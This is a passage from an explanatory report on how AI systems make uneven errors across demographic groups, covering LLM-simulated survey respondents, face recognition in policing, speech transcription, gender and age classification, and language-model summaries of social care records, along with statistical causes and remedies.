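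Relying on identity did not help the models predict individuals' answers. A lookup table that gave the most common answer among real people with similar demographics was right 59% of the time on the US questions, and no model did better. On the international questions, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

The results for gender roles and banks are extreme cases. In runs that mostly produced usable answers, the median excess in the share of variation explained was between 3 and 14 percentage points, and chance may account for some of it. Chen and colleagues calculated the real shares from the full surveys but simulated only about 100 people per question. If 100 people fall into seven political groups at random, the groups' averages will differ enough to explain about 6% of the variation (6/99). Small samples also tend to exaggerate the largest difference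 between simulated groups, as happens with the error rates of small groups. But chance cannot explain a rise from 10% to more than 60%.

### Variation within groups and between them

Chen and colleagues use "flattening" for the loss of differences between groups, and they describe their result as the opposite. The earlier study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson uses the word for the loss of variety within a group, as this report does. The disagreement between the two studies is mostly about wording, because a simulation can lose variety within groups and exaggerate the differences between them at the same time.

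Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, makes this precise because it splits into two parts:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups

η² = variance between groups / total variance

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Average, group A | Average, group B | Within groups | Between groups | Total | Share explained (η²) |
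|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Simulation 1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Simulation 2 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Simulation 3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10% |

Simulation 1 gets both averages right, but 80% of each group answers 3 and the rest are only one step away, so nobody has a strong opinion. Group membership explains five times as much of the variation as it does among real people, entirely because answers vary less within each group. Simulation 2 also triples the difference between the averages.

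Simulation 3 halves the difference between the groups, yet the share explained still rises from 4% to 10%, because variety within the groups shrinks even more. A high η² therefore does not show that a simulation has exaggerated the difference between groups. An evaluator also has to compare the group averages. Chen and colleagues did this and found that for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical difference between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one in the US and 2.5 times internationally. The models they tested seem to have both flattened groups and exaggerated the differences between them.

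### Differences that shrink or reverse

Other researchers have found that simulated groups differ too little. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, used a US survey about economic inequality and another about national identity. They gave 11 openly available models each respondent's demographic details and eight of their earlier answers, then had the models predict other answers. For the typical model, differences between groups were about a fifth as large as in the respondents' actual answers.

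The models reproduced 76% of the clear differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. Religion was especially difficult. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the 11 models showed atheists as more likely to say this.

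The details in the prompts contained useful information about the missing differences that the language models missed. An ordinary statistical model, trained on other people's answers to the same questions, used those details to recover 74% of the typical difference in the first survey and 55% in the second. That training gave the statistical model an advantage, and it isn't possible for a question that no one has answered yet.

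Wang, Shan and Ku then randomly swapped the demographic profiles, so that each person's earlier answers were paired with someone else's details. In reality, people earning $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely to own stocks or similar investments than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the simulated answers, the difference was 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when grouped by people's actual incomes. The models relied on the income in the prompt and inferred almost nothing about wealth from the person's own answers.

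Researchers disagree about the size of group differences partly because they collect answers differently. Wang, Shan and Ku averaged the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer, while many other researchers record one answer per person. Recording only one answer can turn a small difference between groups into a total one, as it did when Claude made predictions from gender alone in the voter study.

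The method of collection cannot be the only cause, however, because Chen and colleagues also found that identity explained too much of the models' answers when they asked for probabilities. The topic also matters. In 52 tests of unmodified models, da Silva and colleagues found that the models shrank the variation between groups in 43 and increased it in nine. The models shrank it in every test on happiness or political ideology, and increased it only in tests on religious attendance and trust in other people.

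A simulation can produce the right amount of variation between groups but get wrong which groups differ. Da Silva and colleagues divided survey respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, age, education and other characteristics. They measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the real answers and in the simulated ones, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked the pairs correctly from most alike to most different. The median correlation was 0.06, which is close to no relationship. Of the nine tests with too much variation, only one had a correlation above 0.1.

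With so many groups, some probably contain few people, so noise in the survey may have lowered these correlations. But giving every group the survey's overall distribution of answers was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 tests, even though this method ignores identity. Extra training on Mexican survey data brought the models' average answers closer to Mexico's but did not make the differences between groups of Mexicans more accurate.

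### The case for simulated respondents

Lisa Argyle and colleagues did much to popularise the idea of replacing survey respondents with language models in their 2023 paper, *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 short biographies based on real survey participants and called the results "silicon samples". According to Li and colleagues, these samples reproduced how different groups answered and how demographics, attitudes and behaviour related to each other.

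The next year, James Bisbee and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They gave ChatGPT the profiles of people from US election surveys and asked how warmly each person felt towards social and political groups. The averages were often close, but the answers varied too little. According to Choi and colleagues, about a third of the relationships between people's characteristics and their feelings were in the wrong direction.

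Models can simulate people more accurately when given more detailed information about them. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,000 people. The model predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, the model gets 68% right. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), however, found that models of specific people capture some of the differences between them but not their individual judgments.

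A common objection to these successes is that the model may have seen the survey results during training. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*) ruled this out by publishing their predictions before anyone had answered the questions. They had GPT-4.1 play 1,271 people from a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, using each person's demographics and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026, and 1,161 residents later answered them too.

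The simulation ranked the questions well by average answer, with a correlation of 0.71 between the predicted and real order, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods. It was especially good at predicting which questions would divide city residents from county residents, and in which direction (0.88), and did fairly well for Black and white residents (0.68). It failed for conservatives and liberals (0.08), but they differed so little on these mostly local questions that even two random halves of the real sample agreed only weakly on which questions divided them (0.35).

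These results are strong evidence that simulated groups can contain real information about how people differ. They also fit with the evidence of flattening, because a simulation can rank differences correctly while getting their sizes wrong. The simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for real residents. Some individual predictions were poor. The model predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for less time than white residents, when the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

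Bafna and colleagues suggest using simulations only to choose survey questions. Real people would still answer them, so a bad prediction might waste space in the questionnaire but would not be published as the opinion of Baltimore's residents.

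## Uneven errors about faces, voices, identity and care records

When a pollster uses a model to simulate people's answers, those people seldom find out which answers it generated for them. Errors about faces, voices, gender and care needs are more personal, because the police, an employer or a council can identify the person concerned and treat them differently.

### Faces: Gender Shades and the US tests

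In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru used their 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians to test three commercial products that guess gender from a face. Overall accuracy ranged from about 88% to 94%. The table shows each product's error rate for four groups.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
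| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

In these errors, the software labels a woman as a man, or occasionally a man as a woman, so the harm is representational unless somebody acts on the label. The companies soon improved their products. When Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM.

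Gender Shades tested how accurately software guesses a person's gender from a photo. People often cite it as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task: deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The main evidence on recognition comes from tests of 189 algorithms that NIST published in December 2019. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

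Algorithms have since become much more accurate, but not equally accurate for everyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises NIST's more recent results. The best algorithm as of March 2026 missed one true match in 500 when comparing police mugshots, at a setting that allowed one false match in a million. But among the ten best algorithms of March 2025, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. False negatives varied much less. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the disparities remained in NIST's September 2026 update of its one-to-one results.

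In the most extreme comparison that the Federation of American Scientists cites, the top algorithm of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That ratio may be imprecise, because estimates for small groups are noisy and dividing one by another adds more noise. NIST also uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and countries may differ in their cameras or in how often they attach the wrong name to a photograph. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is about 1.5 times. That would be a far smaller problem, but the figure comes from a private remark by someone in the industry, while NIST's tests cover over a billion pairs of pictures.

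NIST's pictures are also better than most of the pictures police use. The algorithm best at matching mugshots missed about 18 times as many people when the pictures came from a kiosk camera, and stills from shop cameras are usually worse than kiosk pictures. The Federation of American Scientists reports some evidence that disparities grow as the task gets harder, but nobody has a large collection of poor pictures with reliable names and demographic details to test this on.

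### When police act on a match

A false match can lead an investigator to believe that an innocent person was at the scene of a crime. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. As of March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, and most of the people arrested were Black. Another was a white grandmother from Tennessee, who spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She could not pay her bills from jail and lost her home.

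The harm is both representational and allocative. The match portrays someone as a criminal, and the authorities then take away their liberty and sometimes their livelihood. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and they include only the mistakes that came to light. The software was only partly responsible, because police arrested Gatlin without evidence to corroborate the match.

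Face recognition in shops can do similar harm in public. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it from 2012 to 2020 to look for shoplifters. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers, threw some out and searched an 11-year-old girl. Bystanders would have taken these customers for thieves, even if staff apologised later. Regulators found more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

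### The British police database

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for these searches, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The false positive rate in such a test is the share of searches that return somebody even though the person in the picture is not in the database. The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras 'more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people'* (2025) gives the rates that NPL measured at a lower match threshold:

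| Person in the search picture | False positive rate | False results per 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

An evaluator who compared only racial groups would have missed how unevenly the errors fall among Black people. The 5.5% is an average across women and men, and the rate for women is about 25 times the rate for men.

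When police search for an unknown person and the software returns the wrong one, the error harms the person returned, not the person in the search picture. If the search is for a Black woman, the person harmed is usually another Black woman, because the software tends to confuse people of the same race and sex. She is in the database because police once photographed her in custody, but she may never have been convicted. Some people should not be in the database at all, since inspectors found in 2026 that forces had kept custody pictures they should have deleted.

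### How the threshold produces these figures

The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns only the faces that score above a threshold. Suppose the most similar wrong face in the database scores 50 on average when police search for someone from group A, and 60 for someone from group B. The scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose also that the right face scores 68 on average, with the same spread, when police have a blurry picture of someone who is in the database.

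| Threshold | False positives, group A | False positives, group B | Right person found from a blurry picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 73% |
| 70 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 34% |
| 75 | Less than 0.0001% | 0.13% | 8% |

Raising the threshold from 65 to 75 almost eliminates false positives in both groups. The gap between their false positive rates shrinks from nearly 16 percentage points to about 0.1, although the ratio rises. The stricter setting protects many members of group B from false positives, but it also loses most of the correct answers from blurry pictures.

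In 2024, British police had to choose between less biased facial recognition and more potential matches. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its decision the next month.

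The forces had a reason to object. If false positives in real searches were as rare as in NPL's test, they could account for only a small part of the drop from 56% to 14%, and most of the lost results would have been correct matches, some of them possibly dangerous people. But pictures from real crimes are lower in quality than test pictures, so the true share of wrong results may be much higher. The documents do not show how many of the lost results were suspects and how many were mistakes. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, objects that the technology may be useful to police only if they accept its racial and gender biases.

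The forces' case also depends on people catching the software's mistakes. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL test, a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match and seek other evidence. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, though nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", as The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports.

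There are good reasons to doubt that human checks are enough. The Federation of American Scientists points out that face recognition software is often more accurate than people, and that its mistakes tend to involve pairs of faces that people also find hard to tell apart. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published a report on these searches in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, summarises the findings. Some officers relied too heavily on potential matches and made too few other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why.

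The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. The count may not cover exactly the same searches as the 2024 documents, but a figure so far above 14% suggests forces were not using the stricter threshold. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council had refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

### What the Home Office promises

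The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it describes as having "no statistically significant bias". The *Summary* says, more carefully, that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The claim therefore depends on the setting, and in 2024 forces rejected the setting that reduced bias. A test can also find no significant difference because it included too few people from some groups. Operational tests were due in early 2026, but that November the inspectors still reported that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

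The government was also slow to tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The ICO learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing. The Bridges judgment had already required the police to look for disparities like this one.

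Live cameras have a better record in tests. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using them, according to the parliamentary research office POST. NPL tested Apollo 4, a live facial recognition algorithm from the company Corsight, at three thresholds. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at the two higher thresholds, but does not extend that finding to the lowest. Essex Police nevertheless paused its live cameras after finding potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

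Real use of facial recognition produces few false alerts, which makes disparities hard to establish. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from 3.1 million images, and eight of the ten people were Black or from another ethnic minority. If half of the people who passed the cameras were from ethnic minorities, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If the share was lower, such a result would be less likely by chance. Officers dismissed four of the alerts and spoke to the other six people for less than five minutes each. The allocative harm was small, but a stop in a busy street also lets passers-by see someone the police appear to suspect.

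In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office plans a new law and also promises measures to keep the rules for police and private companies consistent. Those measures might apply to cases like Rite Aid's if they arose in Britain.

### Voices

A wrong transcript attributes words to someone who did not say them. In the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, speech recognition software got at least half the words wrong in 23% of the recorded snippets from Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers. The study's average error rates understate how often transcripts were useless for Black speakers. Black men had the highest average error rate, at 0.41.

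Newer software can also invent whole phrases. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper made up text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The difference is small, but about 38% of the inventions contained something harmful, such as violence or a false claim about someone. In one case, Whisper turned a sentence about a person taking an umbrella into a passage in which he had killed people.

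The word error rate barely reflects this danger, just as it barely reflects a dropped "not". An employer or doctor who reads the transcript will probably notice a garbled sentence, but a fluent sentence that the system made up gives no sign that anything is wrong. The speaker then suffers a representational harm without knowing it, and also an allocative harm if the reader acts on the words.

Speech recognition for people with speech impairments can improve a great deal. In the *Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025), research teams could use more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people with various speech disabilities. Twelve of the 22 teams made fewer errors than an older version of Whisper, and the best team had a word error rate of 0.08, about one word in 12. This is an average over speakers whose speech differs widely, so some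 of them still get much worse transcripts. Specialised systems achieved these results, but someone who phones a bank has to use whatever system the bank has bought.

Accents and first languages also still affect how well ordinary products work. Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, tested 15 speech recognition models on recordings of people from varied language backgrounds saying US street names. The models got 44% of the names wrong on average. These errors would send a driver twice as far from the right place when the speaker's main language was not English.

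Whether a speech recognition error is a representational harm depends mostly on whether anybody reads the transcript as a record of the speaker. An error that sends a taxi to the wrong street doesn't portray the passenger in any particular way, so it is a quality-of-service harm. If the vehicle is an ambulance, the error may also deny someone urgent help.

### The wrong category and the missing one

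A system that assigns an identity can fail in two ways. It may choose the wrong category for someone when a correct one is available, or it may have no category that fits them. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker measured both in *How Computers See Gender* (2019). They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs that people had posted with one of seven hashtags for their own gender, 350 for each, and ran them through five commercial services that label gender. The services' average accuracy was:

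| Gender in the hashtag | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Woman | 98.3% |
| Man | 97.6% |
| Trans woman | 87.3% |
| Trans man | 70.5% |
| Non-binary, agender or genderqueer | 0% |

The services labelled nearly three in ten trans men as women, although the correct label was available. Better software could reduce that figure, but accuracy for non-binary people, in the last row, would stay at zero because the only labels were male and female. Developers may also miss this second failure in testing. If a test set records everyone as male or female, trans men may still appear in it and lower the score when they are misclassified, but non-binary people are either missing or count as correct results when the software gives the same wrong label as the test set.

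Gender Shades compared women with men, so it could show that software misgendered darker-skinned women but not that the software had no label for some people. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research papers on automatic gender recognition and found that almost 95% of them treated gender as binary.

Adding a "non-binary" label to the software would not solve the problem, because being non-binary has no particular look. The software would have to rely on a stereotype, such as short hair with make-up, and would miss non-binary people who don't fit it. A form can add a category and let people choose it, but for software that looks at faces, the safer remedies are to ask people their gender or to give no gender label. Google replaced "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image labelling service in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire gender prediction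 from its face analysis service.

Removing the gender label makes descriptions less useful to people who rely on them, such as blind users, and makes disparities between men and women harder to check. It also does not stop a system from using appearance in less visible ways. But few users need software to guess a stranger's gender, and those who need to know can often ask.

The right to correct a record also helps some people more than others. VP could ask Hungary to change "female" to "male" because the register had an accurate entry available. A non-binary person whose register offers only those two options has no accurate entry to request, though they might ask to add a statement.

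In both cases the harm is representational because mislabeling people denies who they are. It is also allocative when the label controls access. For example, a women's dating service that checked selfies would turn away some trans women and have to treat every non-binary applicant as either a woman or a man.

### Guessing age from a face

Unlike gender, age has a correct value that a birth certificate can confirm. More websites now estimate age from a selfie, to keep children away from pornography or, in Australia, to keep under-16s off social media. In 2024, NIST's first modern test of such software evaluated six algorithms on about 11 million photographs. Errors were almost always larger for women than for men, and no algorithm was the most accurate for every group.

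The Australian government's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) found that some systems were less accurate near the age limit for women and for people who were not white. Errors matter most near the limit because software that misjudges ages by four years on average will seldom mistake a 50-year-old for a child, but will often mistake a 19-year-old for one. Operators can set a buffer, for instance by asking everyone who looks younger than 25 for identification. This keeps out more children but makes more young adults show identification, especially those in groups whose faces the software tends to judge too young.

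Those adults mainly suffer allocative harm and poor service, because they lose access or have to hand over a document that others keep private. Calling a 26-year-old a teenager misrepresents her, but few people will think less of her for it. Someone without a passport or driving licence is worse off, because no second check is available to them.

### Care records

English councils rely partly on social workers' notes to decide what help to give older and disabled people. These notes can run to many pages, so councils have begun to use language models to summarise them. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested whether such summaries depend on the person's gender.

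Rickman took real case notes about 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each record, changing only the gender, so that "Mr Smith" became "Mrs Smith" and "he" became "she". Four language models then summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment, subjects and wording. Because the two records in a pair described the same needs, a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the gender.

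Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of the measures, while Google's Gemma showed the largest. Two models from 2019, BART and T5, showed some. Gemma's summaries of the male versions included more about physical and mental health, and more often used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex". One pair of summaries described Mr Smith as an 84-year-old with a complex medical history and poor mobility, but Mrs Smith, with the same notes, as independent despite her limitations.

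Every sentence in the second summary could be true, since Mrs Smith, like Mr Smith, may well manage parts of her daily life on her own. A checker who compared each sentence with the notes might therefore approve both summaries without noticing that one made the same needs seem less serious. Comparing the two summaries reveals this difference without any ground truth, but it doesn't show which is more accurate. Gemma may have understated women's needs, overstated men's, or both, and a researcher would have to check the notes to find out.

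The representational harm affects both women as a group and each woman whose summary leaves something out. One omission could be an accident of wording, but a consistent pattern of omissions makes women in general look less in need. A woman will rarely see her summary, so she is unlikely to correct it.

The wording of a summary could also lead to serious allocative harm. Under the Care Act 2014, an adult in England generally qualifies for support only if they are unable to manage at least two of a list of everyday tasks, such as washing or preparing meals, and their wellbeing suffers as a result. A summary that drops "unable" therefore omits the fact the decision depends on. A manager who approves budgets from the summary alone would not know what was missing, though a social worker who has visited Mrs Smith might remember it. However, Rickman did not follow any care decisions, so the study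 does not show that a woman received less care.

The models tested were at least a generation old by 2026, so the results can't be assumed to hold for the models councils use now. But Llama 3's result shows that a model can summarise such notes without treating men and women differently, at least on these measures. A council could run the same test on its own records before buying a product, because swapping the gender takes little effort and requires no new personal data.

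Councils also use software that transcribes visits and drafts the notes, so speech recognition errors enter the record before anyone summarises it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed social workers in 17 English and Scottish councils for *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). One described a tool that had wrongly recorded a client as having suicidal thoughts. In another case a child had talked about parents fighting, and the draft referred to fish fingers, flies and trees. A social worker can easily spot the nonsense and ask the child again, but the false entry about suicidal thoughts reads like an ordinary line in a care record, and the next person to open the file would have no reason to doubt it.

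## Why errors gather in some groups, and whether equal accuracy is the cure

Rickman found that Gemma's summaries of care notes described men's and women's needs differently, while Llama 3's did not. A council that finds such a gap in its own software has to know the cause before choosing a remedy. More training data will help if the software was trained on too few examples of a group, but not if the notes about that group leave out the facts that matter.

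### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that remains when a model makes the best possible use of its inputs. If two people have identical profiles but voted differently, a model that sees only the profiles must be wrong about one of them.
- Bias, in this technical sense, is the error that comes from a model of the wrong shape. A straight line fits a curved relationship badly, however many points there are, and the curve may be sharper in one group than in another.
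- Variance is the error that comes from the luck of the draw. If a developer trained the same model on a different sample, its answers about some people would change.

For errors measured as squared distances, the parts simply add up, and so do the differences between groups:

gap = | (noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B) |

For yes-or-no answers the parts carry weights, because a chance change can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

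More data mainly reduces variance. As the number of training examples n grows, a group's error typically falls along a curve towards a floor:

error = floor + α / n^β

The floor consists of the noise and any bias that more data can't remove, while α and β set how fast the rest shrinks. Suppose α is 3 and β is ½, so that the second term is 3 divided by the square root of n:

| | Examples now | Floor | Error now | Error with 90,000 examples |
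|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10,000 | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| Group B | 900 | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| Group C | 10,000 | 12% | 15% | 13% |

Accuracy looks equally poor for groups B and C today. More examples would raise group B's accuracy to group A's, but would do little for group C.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag found both patterns in real data. They trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 records to 10,000 shrank the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. But their fitted curves suggest that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. Another model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. Its squared error was 0.36 for female authors and 0.22 for male authors, and the curves suggest that more reviews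 of books by the less represented gender might close the gap completely.

A group's size is a poor guide to which pattern applies. In a third test, a model predicted from clinical notes which intensive care patients would die in hospital. Its predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though White patients made up 71%. Before paying for new data, a developer can check which pattern applies by training on a quarter of the existing records, then half, then all of them, and seeing whether the group's error is still falling.

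Training a separate model for each group can increase variance, even though it seems like a natural remedy for bias. In preliminary tests, Chen, Johansson and Sontag found that it raised the error for both groups, because each model had fewer examples and could not learn from the other group's.

### Weak inputs and wrong labels

If the inputs are less informative about one group, the remedy is to collect additional information about its members. In the census data, the model missed 41% of the high earners among women in executive or managerial jobs, but 16% among their male counterparts. In all other jobs, it missed 54% of the high earners among women and 46% among men. Chen, Johansson and Sontag suspect that the available facts explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help.

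Noise is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that textbooks call it irreducible because it comes from the data and not from the learning process. Noise is also hard to estimate, since nobody has the best possible model to compare with.

An input can also be wrong more often for one group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, gave readings that were too high for darker-skinned patients and so delayed their treatment. A model that relied on those readings would have described the patients as healthier than they were, and the remedy would have been a better device.

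Biased labels are the hardest cause to deal with, because the evaluation usually has the same bias. Mittelstadt et al. describe systems that choose patients for extra care and use the cost of past treatment as a proxy for illness. Patients who had trouble getting treatment cost less, so they look healthier. With more records of the same kind, a model would only learn this error more precisely. Chen, Johansson and Sontag's method can't detect the error, because their analysis excludes historical bias in the labels.

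Random mistakes in labels are less damaging than one-sided ones. Suppose 60% of the people with a certain profile need care. If clerks enter the wrong answer for a random 10% of people, 58% of the records will show a need, and the best guess for this profile is still yes. If the clerks instead overlook 30% of the people in need, only 42% of the records will show a need, so a model that learns from them perfectly will predict no need for everyone with the profile. Enough data can overcome random mistakes, but one-sided ones require new labels or a different target, closer to what the system is supposed to measure.

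### One threshold for everyone

Scores that are right on average can still misrepresent a group once someone applies a cutoff. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so they are likely to be under-represented when an organisation selects people by risk.

Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups need a home visit. The notes on group A are detailed, so the software can give half the group a 70% chance of needing a visit and the other half 10%. The notes on group B contain so little detail that the software gives everyone 40%. If the council visits everyone above 50%, it visits half of group A and nobody in group B. This cutoff overstates the need in group A by 10 percentage points and understates it in group B by 40.

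A lower threshold for group B would not help here, because it would select everybody. Separate thresholds work when a group's scores rank its members correctly but are all too low. They also require data on each person's group, or a guess at it.

### Personas built from real answers

In the voter study, the model most likely made errors about men and women because it gave too much weight to identity. Deleting gender from the profiles helped, but deleting race did harm. Another possible remedy is to keep the label and tell the model more about the person. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how much real data this takes.

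Researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet use records of what people had reviewed, bought or said in surveys to write personas, which are short descriptions of individuals, and to guess each person's demographics. To simulate a group, they picked the 30 personas that seemed most certain to belong to it, asked the model to estimate how each would answer, and averaged the results. They compared this with a model given only one label, such as "You are Male".

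The table shows total variation distances for the General Social Survey. A lower figure means a closer match to the real answers.

| Source of the personas | Distance with personas | Distance with one label |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Film reviews | 0.169 | 0.151 |
| Shopping histories | 0.163 | 0.151 |
| A survey about guns, demographics guessed | 0.167 | 0.151 |
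| The same, matched by real demographics | 0.154 | 0.151 |
| 80% of the target survey, demographics guessed | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| The same, with real demographics | 0.134 | 0.149 |

The last two rows are averages over three runs, which tested the personas on the held-out 20% of questions. Personas from other sources rarely beat a single label on any of the study's five surveys. One reason is that the model often put people in the wrong group, for example by matching a woman's persona to the men. In all 12 comparisons between surveys, matching by people's real demographics made the simulation more accurate.

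Even personas built from answers to the target survey itself did worse than the label when they lacked real demographics. With real demographics, they beat the label in each of the three runs, but by a clear margin only when the model had seen 80% of the questions. At 20%, 40% and 60%, the two methods performed almost equally.

Lee and colleagues also compared results by group size. The personas from the target survey were the most accurate for small, medium and large groups, and their advantage was greatest for small ones. This is encouraging because most simulations have the least information about small groups. But real members of those groups first had to answer most of the survey, so the method can fill in a few missing answers but can't replace the interviews. The study also defined groups by one trait at a time, so it doesn't show how well the personas would represent, say, older Black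 women.

### Would equal accuracy remove the harm?

Suppose a developer has dealt with all these causes and can make a system equally accurate for everyone. One natural argument is that this would solve the problem. On this view, the system harmed one group by making extra errors about it. Equal accuracy would remove those errors, so the system would portray every group equally well and no group would have a complaint.

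The starting premise is too broad. An accurate tag can demean, and even when two groups suffer the same number of errors, one group's can be far more hurtful, as the gorilla label showed. A defender of equal accuracy can fairly reply that it was only meant to cure the harm from unequal error, but the rest of the argument has problems even with this narrower aim.

### Making the better-served group worse off

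Equal accuracy removes a group's extra errors only if the developer achieves it by improving the service for that group. Mittelstadt and his co-authors show that common methods achieve it partly by making the service worse for better-served groups, which they call levelling down.

Their example is software that predicts lung cancer. Suppose it catches 80% of future cancers among white patients and 60% among Black patients. The developers reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with those the software is least sure about, until it catches 70% of cancers in that group and more false alarms would be unacceptable. The developers could close the remaining gap by moving some white patients from high to low risk. Of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, the software would then miss 300 instead of 200, and no Black patient would benefit.

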